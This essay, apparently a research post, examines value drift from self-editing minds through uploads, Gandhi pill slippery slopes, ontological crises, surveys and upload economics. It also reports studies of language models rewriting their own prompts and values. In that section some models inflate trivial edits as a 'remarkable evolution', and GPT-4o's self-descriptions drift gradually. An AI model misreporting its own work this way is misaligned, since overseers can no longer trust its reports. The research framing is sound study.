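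Yudkowsky's other example is psychosis. A chemical imbalance so slight that researchers still struggle to identify it can convince an ordinary student that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. Yudkowsky also expects the danger to grow with each edit, because the first few may use up whatever tolerance the brain had. Trying an edit on a copy first would catch some problems, but some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and the upload might not notice its goals shifting gradually.

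People can already miss such changes. One reader took an antidepressant that greatly improved his mood and energy, but it also made him more stubborn and drew him into pointless arguments. He thought a less introspective person would not have noticed the stubbornness. This is only one man's report, but an upload would probably consider a similar mood edit safe.

The best general reply to Yudkowsky is that living things are robust. Brains often recover some function after severe injury, and a brain given slightly more tissue might learn to use it if the changes came slowly. But natural selection could make brains robust only against problems our ancestors commonly met, such as losing a few neurons, and doubled frontal lobes were not among them. A brain that compensates for damage may also cancel out an intended improvement in the same way.

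### Why evolution hasn't done it already

An upload could screen out some bad edits by asking why people don't already have the trait it wants. Yudkowsky (1996) gave an early version of this test in *Algernon's Law*, arguing that any simple change that made people much cleverer must have had a drawback for our ancestors, or natural selection would have spread it.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turned the idea into a general test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone proposing an enhancement has to explain why we haven't already evolved to be that way. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updated the test and gave three kinds of acceptable answer. The last column of the table applies each kind to uploads.

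| Answer | Example in humans | Application to an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions have changed | More mental energy would burn more calories, which used to be scarce | It runs on electricity, and its brain needn't fit through a birth canal |
| Evolution couldn't get there | A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so there may be no gradual path to having none | An editor can change many parts at once |
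| We want something else | Contraception | It may not care how many descendants it has |

Changed conditions probably matter most for abilities. The brain makes up 2% of our weight but uses about 20% of our energy, and about 60% in newborns. A bigger or busier brain could therefore have used too much energy to be worthwhile on the savannah and still be worthwhile for an upload with cheap power. The case for drugs that replace sleep is weaker, because sleep does more than save energy. Scientists poorly understand its other functions, so plentiful food isn't enough to show that we can do with less sleep.

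The third answer is the most tempting for an upload that wants to edit its feelings. Sexual jealousy may have helped our ancestors leave more descendants, and an upload that doesn't care about descendants could conclude that jealousy is safe to delete. But this evolutionary history explains only why people are jealous. If jealousy and devotion partly depend on the same circuits, deleting one could weaken the other. Bostrom and Sandberg say that users of the test must still check for side effects. The test gives little help in predicting which of the upload's other values an edit will disturb.

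The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, proposed a change that should avoid the problem. If every part of an emulation ran faster by the same factor, the balance between the parts would stay the same. We also know why evolution didn't make this change: neurons can fire only so fast. Hanson's book about a society of uploads, *The Age of Em* (2016), also treats speed differently from other changes. Its uploads run at many different speeds, but engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks to them because brains are still poorly understood.

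Another reader objected that brains learn partly from the time between events, and that the outside world would not speed up. To an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human, a friend's two-second pause would last more than half an hour. The upload could avoid this by living among equally fast minds in a virtual world. Its brain would then work normally, but it would soon have little in common with its slower friends, and living in different company might change its values.

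### A hundred small edits

*Preference stability* sets out a popular thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can see that people would die. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi is instead offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be one of the most peaceful people alive and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

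If each pill removes 1% of Gandhi's remaining reluctance, he has 0.99ⁿ of the original amount after *n* pills. The table compares two rules for approving the next pill. One requires him to keep at least 99% of the reluctance he had just before taking it, and the other at least 90% of what he started with.

| Pill | Reluctance left | Compared with the last step | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
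| 1st | 99% | Passes | Passes |
| 10th | 90.4% | Passes | Passes |
| 11th | 89.5% | Passes | Fails |
| 100th | 36.6% | Passes | Fails |
| 500th | 0.7% | Passes | Fails |

Alexander adds the percentages together, so five pills leave 95% and 100 leave nothing. The eleventh pill would fail the second rule under either calculation.

These figures assume that every step pushes in the same direction. If each edit were as likely to raise Gandhi's reluctance by 1% as to lower it, 100 edits would typically leave it within about 10% of where it started. Small accidental errors are therefore less dangerous than small edits with a common cause, such as an employer who repeatedly pays for edits that slightly weaken a worker's conscience.

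Alexander explains why Gandhi wouldn't stop in time. The original Gandhi might decide that he can safely take at most five pills. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. If every version is comfortable with losing five more percentage points, Gandhi ends up on a killing rampage through Delhi.

This requires a Gandhi who doesn't look ahead. Suppose each pill still removes one point, but every version of him knows exactly how the later ones will choose. With five points left, he would keep taking pills until he had none. With six left, he would refuse the next pill, because he knows it would lead to zero and he won't accept a loss of more than five points. The same reasoning makes him stop at 12, 18 and every other multiple of six up to 96. So the original Gandhi could take four pills, collect $4 million and trust himself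 to refuse the fifth.

But this safety is fragile. If every version would tolerate a loss of only four points, the stopping places would be multiples of five. Gandhi, with 100 points, would already be at a stopping place and should refuse even the first pill. A small mistake about how his later selves will think could therefore send him past the place where he expected to stop.

Alexander recommends a fixed stopping point that doesn't depend on such predictions. He calls it a Schelling fence, after Schelling points, arbitrary places that matter because people treat them as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. 95%-Gandhi would want to move the fence to 90%, so the penalty has to be one he still cares about.

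Alexander finds the same pattern in staying up late to play a computer game. At midnight, playing for ten more minutes seems harmless, and it seems just as harmless at 12:10. A player who decided in advance to stop at midnight can treat the decision as a choice between stopping now and probably playing all night.

For an upload, comparing each edit with the original is a better rule than comparing it with the last version, but it requires something to measure, and nobody can precisely measure a value such as a person's reluctance to murder. An upload could instead answer 100 difficult moral questions before its first edit, answer them again after each edit, and stop when more than ten answers differed from the first set. That would catch slow drift on the subjects the questions covered, but it would also stop an upload that had changed more than ten answers for excellent reasons.

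### When a value no longer refers to anything clear

Values can also become unclear without anyone editing them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a more accurate model, its goal may no longer be well defined, which De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all.

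Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, but de Blanc, like Hibbard, rejects this because the agent might manipulate those inputs, and prefers to translate the old goal into the new model.

The translation, φ, gives the probability that each state in the new model counts as each state in the old one. The value of a new state *s*′ is then the average value of the old states it might count as:

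*U*new(*s*′) = Σ φ(*s* | *s*′) × *U*old(*s*), summed over every old state *s*.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

To find φ, de Blanc's program also looked for a translation in the other direction, from the old model to the new. It scored each pair of translations by translating a location into the old model, predicting the result of a move there, and translating that result back. A pair scored higher the closer this came to the new model's own prediction. The program ran the same check in reverse, and another on what the agent would see. It then made small changes to the translations and kept those that improved the score.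 The table shows the best result from ten runs. The right-hand column applies φ to a different goal, which is to stand in the old model's second location.

| New location | Counts as old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
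| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would now count the middle of the corridor as half a success. The old goal had no half successes, so a reasonable translation has slightly changed the goal.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it would take too long on large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions, but those would change for someone moving from a body into a computer.

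He notes that humans face these crises too. A woman might spend her life trying to make her dead father proud of her and then stop believing in an afterlife. Most discoveries cause less trouble. People who learned that heat is the motion of molecules still wanted warm houses. The difficult cases are those in which something a person valued turns out not to exist or to be two things. An upload who had promised to love her husband until death would face the second kind if he copied himself. Matching the structures of her old and new models might show that both men fit the description of her husband equally well, but she would still have to decide what she owed each of them.

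Refusing to learn would seldom be a sensible way for someone to protect her values, because a person with a false picture of the world will often fail to get what she wants. But before her picture of the world changes, she could write down why she values something. If she wanted her father to be proud of her because she admired his honesty, she could still try to be honest afterwards.

### Is value drift bad?

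People's values change throughout their lives without anyone editing their minds, and most people seem content with the results. One of Yudkowsky's readers took this as a sign that we needn't worry about drift after an upgrade, because our new goals will be an improvement by their own standards. Another replied that someone who deleted his own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* makes the same point about whole societies. Almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. So a society's later approval of how its values changed is as weak a test of those changes as an upload's approval of its own edits.

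Hanson doubts that our present values deserve special protection. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he points out that human cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would give our descendants very different values from ours even without AI. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he also says that people experience more of this change in a single lifetime when change is faster and lives are longer, so older people must live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. An upload that lived for centuries would face this problem repeatedly.

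In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that hostility to strange descendants is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts to support descendants even when they differ greatly from us. He counts AIs as descendants because they will inherit much of our culture. He compares people who fear them to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case people in space one day outnumbered those at home.

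This is a good argument against fearing descendants merely because they are strange, but a weak one for wanting whatever they want. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, what we value isn't the same as what natural selection favours, so a parent can reasonably hope that her descendants will be kind as well as numerous. Hanson himself is concerned about some changes. He discusses how cultural drift threatens civilization in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, and on his website, *Robin D. Hanson*, he calls it the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility.

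Carlsmith would instead ask whether the earlier people would approve of the later values if they understood them and thought hard about them. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if we explained why. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson thinks values have changed mainly because people adapted to new circumstances, with reason playing a small part. Carlsmith answers that if the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, their example gives us no reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value, and wants to leave room for moral progress. Someone who feared every change could do great harm by locking in the values of a single moment.

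### Reasons, damage and manipulation

It seems better to judge a change by how it came about than by its size. For example, one woman might give up meat because she toured a slaughterhouse and was appalled by the suffering, and another because a small stroke made meat taste disgusting. The first woman would probably still eat meat if the animals had been well treated, but nothing the second could have learned would have made a difference. The first change came through reasons, because it depended on what was true. The second didn't, and neither does an edit that would produce its new value whatever the facts were.

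But plenty of good changes in values don't come through reasons. A drug might help a severely depressed man care about his garden again when argument can't. He has no cause to regret the change if he wanted it beforehand and knew roughly what the drug would do. People also fall in love without being argued into it, and many of the changes in a new parent happen the same way.

Manipulation can also work entirely by giving reasons. A faster mind that knew an upload well could choose, from thousands of true stories about strangers, the forty most likely to make the upload hate strangers. Every story would be accurate and relevant, and the upload would have changed its mind in response to evidence. It would still have been manipulated, because the other mind chose the evidence for its effect and left out everything on the other side.

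The line is hardest to draw when an edit changes how a mind weighs reasons. After 100 pills, Gandhi might find a case for assassination convincing. He could truthfully say that an argument persuaded him, but the same argument would not have persuaded the original Gandhi.

An upload could check for this kind of drift by presenting the argument for its changes to an unedited copy of itself. The comments on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, a 2013 post about extrapolating what people would want after many rounds of reflection, discuss a similar test. The later self may send the earlier one only text, consisting of "if this, then that" statements, each with a probability. The commenter who considered this restriction wasn't sure it would rule out brainwashing. It was also unclear how many racists their reformed later selves would persuade, so the test might reject a change that was an improvement.

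The test can therefore pass a bad change or fail a good one, but it would still be useful as a warning. If the unedited copy hears the full argument for the change and is still appalled, the upload could postpone its next edit for a year and look for what the last one disturbed, or let someone it trusts decide whether to reverse that edit. A year is short in a life that may last for centuries, and a good argument will still hold after the delay.

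## What happens when people and AI systems are offered changes to themselves?

Nobody has had to decide whether to edit jealousy out of a mind, because it can't be done yet. The closest evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical drugs, patients whose brain implants changed their behavior, and AI systems that rewrote their own instructions.

### Which traits people would change with a pill

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a blog post on the research, lists 19 traits from least fundamental, with reflexes and rote memory at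 the start, to most fundamental, with empathy and kindness at the end. Mood was sixteenth, so many people would probably hesitate to accept a permanently higher mood, the change David Pearce recommends most strongly.

People might have had other reasons for their answers. One reader of the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that saying "I want to be kinder" sounds like admitting you are unkind. Another reader had pictured a pill that made her kinder in every encounter, even where she was already kind enough. When she instead imagined becoming better at noticing when kindness was called for, she liked the idea.

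Later research counts against embarrassment as the main explanation. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, 800 people said how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and 958 people who knew them well said how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait a person already had. The second group was answering about other people, so its members weren't protecting their own reputations.

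A simpler explanation may be that people leave their kindness alone because they see little to gain from changing it. *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* reports three studies, with 856 participants in total, in which people most wanted to improve the traits that they expected to make them happier and help them reach their goals. They expected moral improvement to bring fewer of these benefits. If so, they might feel differently about an edit that made kindness benefit them more.

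Identity still seems to play some part. In a 2015 survey, 1,408 people in Canada and the United States each read about someone who took a pill to enhance one trait. They tended to be less comfortable with the pill if they thought it changed the person's core features, but the correlation was modest. Those who objected mostly said that the person didn't need the pill.

The method matters too. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully whose school offers a four-week programme to increase empathy, using either a daily pill or a daily video game. They took the answers as evidence that the means matter morally. This may help explain why people who would refuse a kindness pill still hope to become kinder. In a survey of 6,800 adults, at least 78% at every age wanted to increase on each of five broad dimensions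 of personality, one of which includes kindness. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to name one change that would make them more moral, and the most common answer was more compassion.

None of these people had to live with the changes they were asked about. Riis and colleagues also found that an advertising line could easily shift people's answers. When the line presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self, instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer showed the usual preference for changing less fundamental ones. A well-written advertisement might therefore overcome an upload's reluctance to edit its kindness.

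### A patient who chose to stay manic

Deep brain stimulation treats the movement problems of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through wires implanted in the brain. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator let him move but also made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs didn't help. With the stimulator off he was calm but confined to bed.

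His doctors switched it off, judged him competent to decide, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with a working body and mania rather than in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that barely moved.

This is a real choice with lasting consequences, and the doctors asked the man to make it while he was unaltered. His answer therefore avoids the problem of a mind approving whatever an edit has made it like. But it doesn't show that he valued the mania. He may have disliked the prospect and accepted it so that he could walk. An upload could presumably fix its movement without changing its mood, so it would seldom face such a hard trade-off.

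Later studies looked at larger groups. In 2006 the neurologist Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients with Parkinson's whose movement had improved greatly after the operation, and 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Lewis and colleagues (2015) found that 22% of patients reported a change in their own personality, while 44% of caregivers reported a change in the patient's. The caregivers could be mistaken, since they were also adjusting to the patient's sudden independence. But if they were right, about half of the patients who changed didn't notice, and an upload that relied on its own impression of an edit might miss changes too.

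It is hard to know how much of this the stimulation caused. The disease itself alters mood and motivation, and doctors usually reduce medication after surgery, which can alter them too. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that claims about stimulation changing people's personalities relied heavily on a few case reports, and the Dutch patient's case is among the most cited.

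### Who approves of uploading

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies, with 952 participants in all, on how people judge someone who uploads his mind. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared a lot about purity, were more likely to condemn uploading. People who feared death and disapproved of suicide were more likely to accept it, which suggests that they saw it as a way of surviving.

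In a 2021 study, Laakasuo's group found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for gain, approved more of mind uploading. If approval predicted who would volunteer, the first uploads might be more manipulative than average. But it may not predict that very well, because someone can think others have the right to upload without wanting to do it themselves, and the participants were judging a story about a procedure that doesn't exist.

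### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Every run began with an empty one and then repeated these steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note left by the previous round.
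2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It tests the draft by holding conversations with a copy of itself that uses it.
4. It writes down what it found.
5. It adopts the draft, or rejects it and tries again, or ends the run by declaring that no further change would help.

In each run, Stroganov gave the model one of three instructions. The first set no goal and said that doing nothing was fine. The second was to make itself happier and the third was to make itself better, with the model left to decide what that meant. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. Stroganov limited runs to 20 rounds but let one continue to 101. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared it was finished.

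| Model | Do anything | Become happier | Improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 (11%) |

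Opus usually stopped within three rounds. It held about 14 test conversations per round and rejected 72% of its drafts. GPT-4o held fewer than three per round and rejected 4%, and its longest run was still going after 101 rounds. So the models that stopped early also required more evidence for a change. That can't fully explain why they stopped, because Gemini rejected 44% of its drafts and still rarely stopped.

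Each cell had only three runs, so one different outcome would move a rate by 33 percentage points. Companies may add their own hidden instructions, which could account for some of the differences. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What the models wrote when told to become happier

The six models described happiness very differently. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its happy prompt from 269 words to eight over six rounds: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Claude Opus wrote about being at ease with not knowing its own nature, and Grok-4 wrote about contentment and playfulness. GPT-5.1 gave itself permission to feel glad, stop without second-guessing and like how it works. It kept adding permissions until one prompt reached 2,813 words.

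Gemini invented a series of characters, each finding fault with the one before. The Weaver enjoyed tying threads together, until the Gardener objected that a tapestry is dead and can't grow. Both came back several times in the same run, and Gemini never settled on either.

GPT-4o's prompts changed most in how they described the model itself. In an early round of one run, its prompt included a statement that an AI doesn't experience emotions in the human sense. By the tenth round the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI, and near the end it included the words "I find deep joy". This looks like the gradual change that someone would miss by comparing each version with the previous one instead of the original.

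Prompts in the happiness runs also referred to the user much less often, at 31% on average compared with 99% in the improvement runs. The models may have been following their instruction, which said explicitly that the goal was to make the model happier and not the user, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that a mind pursuing its own happiness forgets other people.

None of this is good evidence that any model became happier. Stroganov had no way to check whether the models felt what they described. A model trained on human writing can describe joy on request, as a novelist can for a character.

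### Which stated values lasted

Stroganov also checked which values the models embraced in their first and last prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold, appearing in four of GPT-4o's nine runs. A search of all 134 prompts from the runs with no assigned goal found no words about domination, deception or seizing power.

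The values were less stable than this may suggest. A value counted as shared even if it was missing from four of a model's nine runs, and in 22 of the 54 runs the wording for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty appeared in one prompt and disappeared from the next. The values that lasted probably came from training. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models'.

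Some models in the study also failed to live up to what they wrote. GPT-4o kept writing commitments to accuracy and transparency into its prompts, but in round 50 of its longest run it replaced words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded", left the prompt's structure unchanged, and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called it "a genuine step forward". An instruction to be honest in a model's self-written prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest.

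*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) recommends for a similar reason that regulators test for deception by watching what AI systems do rather than asking them about themselves. Behavioural tests have limits too, since none of the 19 studies it reviewed gave strong grounds for predicting how a system would behave in real use.

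### Whether the edits were improvements

Stroganov tested whether the changes in the improvement runs had made the models any better. For each sampled change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The model, running under the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If its verdict changed with the order, Stroganov recorded no clear difference. (Gemini is missing because Google had stopped offering the model by then.)

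| Model | First prompt against no prompt: better / worse / unclear | Later edits against the previous prompt: better / worse / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| All five | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

Writing a first prompt helped more often than it hurt, mostly for the Claude models. In 60 comparisons of later changes, all of which the models had adopted as improvements, the judges preferred the new version nine times and the old one 11 times. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

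One weakness of the test is that each model judged itself. GPT-4o's 20 unclear results may mean that its edits had no effect, as the reshuffled adjectives suggest, but a judge that always favoured whichever answer came first would produce the same results. The check also compared each prompt only with the one before it, so it could have missed a slow decline over 20 rounds. An outside judge comparing the last prompt with the first would be a better test, for both models and uploads.

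Even a perfect test of these prompts would provide little evidence about editing a mind, because the experiment did not alter any model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training and determine how it responds to any text. The edits were closer to someone changing the note above her desk than to changing her brain, since the same person is still there to take the note down if it turns out to be a mistake.

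### Coding agents that could revise their values

The value statements in Stroganov's study may have had little effect on what the models did. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested such an effect directly in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. The agent read a short statement of values at the start of every session.

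Four sets of values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. Under "openness", the agent was instructed to prefer bold transformations and treat nothing as finished. Under "conservation", it was instructed to take small, well-tested steps and regard a solved problem as done. "Enhancement" was about beating the record, and "transcendence" was about serving everyone the work reaches. One control group read that it had no inherent values, and another read a passage of similar length about birdsong and autumn light.

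Each group had ten runs on each of six tasks. With the tasks put on a common scale, a randomly chosen openness run beat a randomly chosen run without values about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. A conservation run did so about 37% of the time. Openness also led to longer and more complicated programs on average.

The size of the effect depended on the task and the model. Openness had no advantage in the number game 2048, where the agents that had read about birdsong scored significantly worse than those with no values. With 30 comparisons of this kind, one or two would probably look significant by chance. On the task where openness most outperformed conservation, it kept its advantage with a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet, but not with the even cheaper Haiku.

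That task was to draw a boundary on a map of fish that enclosed as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Liang and colleagues used it to see what happened when the agents could rewrite their values in every session. The table gives the average scores.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent can revise them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
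| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Birdsong | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to about a third of its former size. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and become highly specific to the task.

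It seems more likely that the revisions diluted the agents' original values than that the agents learned which values worked. Learning would fit the conservation group's improvement, but the openness group started with the most successful values and did worse after revising them. The revisions may have buried the original values in advice about fish or pulled every group back towards the model's usual way of working. Comparing the revised statements with what the model writes when it starts with no values would help to tell these explanations apart.

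The result suggests that an agent allowed to revise its working principles can make a good set worse, even when its goal stays fixed and each session's work gets a score. It isn't a test of the theorem that a realistic agent protects its original goal, because the agents' goal was a high score throughout and the value statements mostly described how to pursue it.

### Where the human and AI results can be compared

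Many people would refuse a pill for kindness, whereas all 18 of Stroganov's runs with no assigned goal produced at least one new prompt, even though the instruction allowed the model to do nothing. This difference doesn't show that people are more protective of themselves than AI systems are, because the people were asked to alter a character they already had, while the models started with a blank page and their training rewards them for using the tools they are given. A closer comparison would offer a model specific changes to a detailed prompt it had used for months, and make refusing them as easy as accepting them.

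The effect of wording is easier to compare, because researchers in both fields reworded an offer or a value while trying to keep its meaning. Riis and colleagues found that a new tagline removed people's preference for leaving their fundamental traits alone. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules and as a set of outcomes to aim for. Both versions scored significantly lower on the fish task than the original, by 12,268 and 10,864 points respectively. The rewrites were also longer, so the phrasing may not be the only cause.

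Someone writing a value specification before an edit might want to describe the edit in several ways. If she would accept it when it's described as "becoming who you really are" but refuse it when it's described as "changing your personality", she hasn't yet settled what she wants to protect.

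## What would competition among uploads do to their wellbeing?

An upload who knows exactly what she wants to protect could still lose it if protecting it costs money, even if nobody edits or tricks her. Suppose she keeps her evenings for her friends, while a rival makes 100 copies of himself who all work through the night. If the copies do her job for less, she may have to give up her evenings to pay for the computer she runs on. Or she could keep her evenings while minds like his become nearly the whole population. She can live by her values only while she can afford to, which depends on what everyone else does.

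### Income per head when minds can copy themselves

Average incomes have risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than population. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) identifies two limits on population growth. Many couples want fewer children than they could support, and a couple can have only about one child a year, who then takes around fifteen years to mature. Uploading removes the second limit, because a copy of an upload is a skilled adult as soon as it is made.

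Suppose output doubles every four weeks, which would be astonishingly fast, while uploads double their numbers every week.

| Weeks | Output | Uploads | Output per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 1/64 |
| 12 | 8 | 4,096 | 1/512 |

Income per head falls to an eighth of its starting level in the first four weeks. It can't fall forever, because an upload that can't pay for its hardware stops running. If the average upload's income starts at eight times its running costs, it only just covers those costs after four weeks, and from then on the population can grow only as fast as output.

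A few uploads willing to copy themselves would be enough to drive down wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She doesn't need to be rich, because lenders will pay for the copy's hardware if its wages can repay them. She keeps copying herself until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. By then many other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

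### How a small disadvantage adds up

Copying also changes which values are common. Minds that spend more of their income on making copies leave more minds like themselves, and the copies inherit the habit. The same selection pressure acts on humans, but too slowly for our desires to have adapted to modern life. Bostrom points out that people who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm and egg banks, but few people do.

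Suppose two groups of uploads each own half of the world's resources. One group works all the time, while the other keeps some hours for music and friends, so the first group's holdings grow 1% more each period. After 100 periods, the music lovers own 27% of the total, and after 500 they own 0.7%. After 1,000 they own 1/(1 + 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 0.005%. If a period is a week, 1,000 periods take about 19 years.

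How bad this is for the music lovers depends on whether total holdings grow. If the total is fixed, their holdings shrink about ten-thousandfold, and nearly all of them must disappear or give up the music. But if their own holdings grew by 2% a period, they would end up with about 400 million times what they started with. They would be very rich and still have their music, although others would own almost everything.

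Bostrom distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted and thinks the second would also be a disaster, because the faster group would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Someone who only wants the people she knows and their descendants to live well could worry less about the second, but she would still have to worry about whether a group with 0.005% of the world's wealth could stop the others from taking that wealth.

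The calculation assumes that the 1% gap never closes. The music lovers could adopt the other group's better tools and still spend their evenings on music, and rest might make them more inventive. Selection removes a valued activity only if it continues to put those who do it at a disadvantage.

### Minds that hire out their functions

Bostrom calls an agent "eudaemonic" if it keeps consciousness and does some things for their own sake. He describes two ways such agents could lose out while the economy grew larger and more sophisticated.

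One risk is outsourcing. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialist program is cheaper, then use a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Modules built to a common standard would spread because they work together better, and minds that insisted on doing their own thinking would gradually lose ground to those that didn't. In the end there may be only modules trading with one another, with no conscious mind left to enjoy the enormous wealth.

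This requires that minds can be divided into modules that work independently. Bostrom accepts that this may not be possible, since a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. In that case, bundles of modules about the size of a human mind could remain the most efficient. He doubts that we can count on this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or connect them to parts of other brains.

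In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, friendship, sport and parenthood helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but the fittest upload might spend every hour on repetitive calculations that slightly improve some product.

Kaj Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares such changes to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In 1967 Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to replicate, and kept moving the products to fresh dishes. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. It no longer had to infect anything, so strands that dropped the unused instructions copied themselves faster. But the RNA only had to replicate, whereas customers would require uploads to be useful, so curiosity and a talent for getting on with colleagues might well survive.

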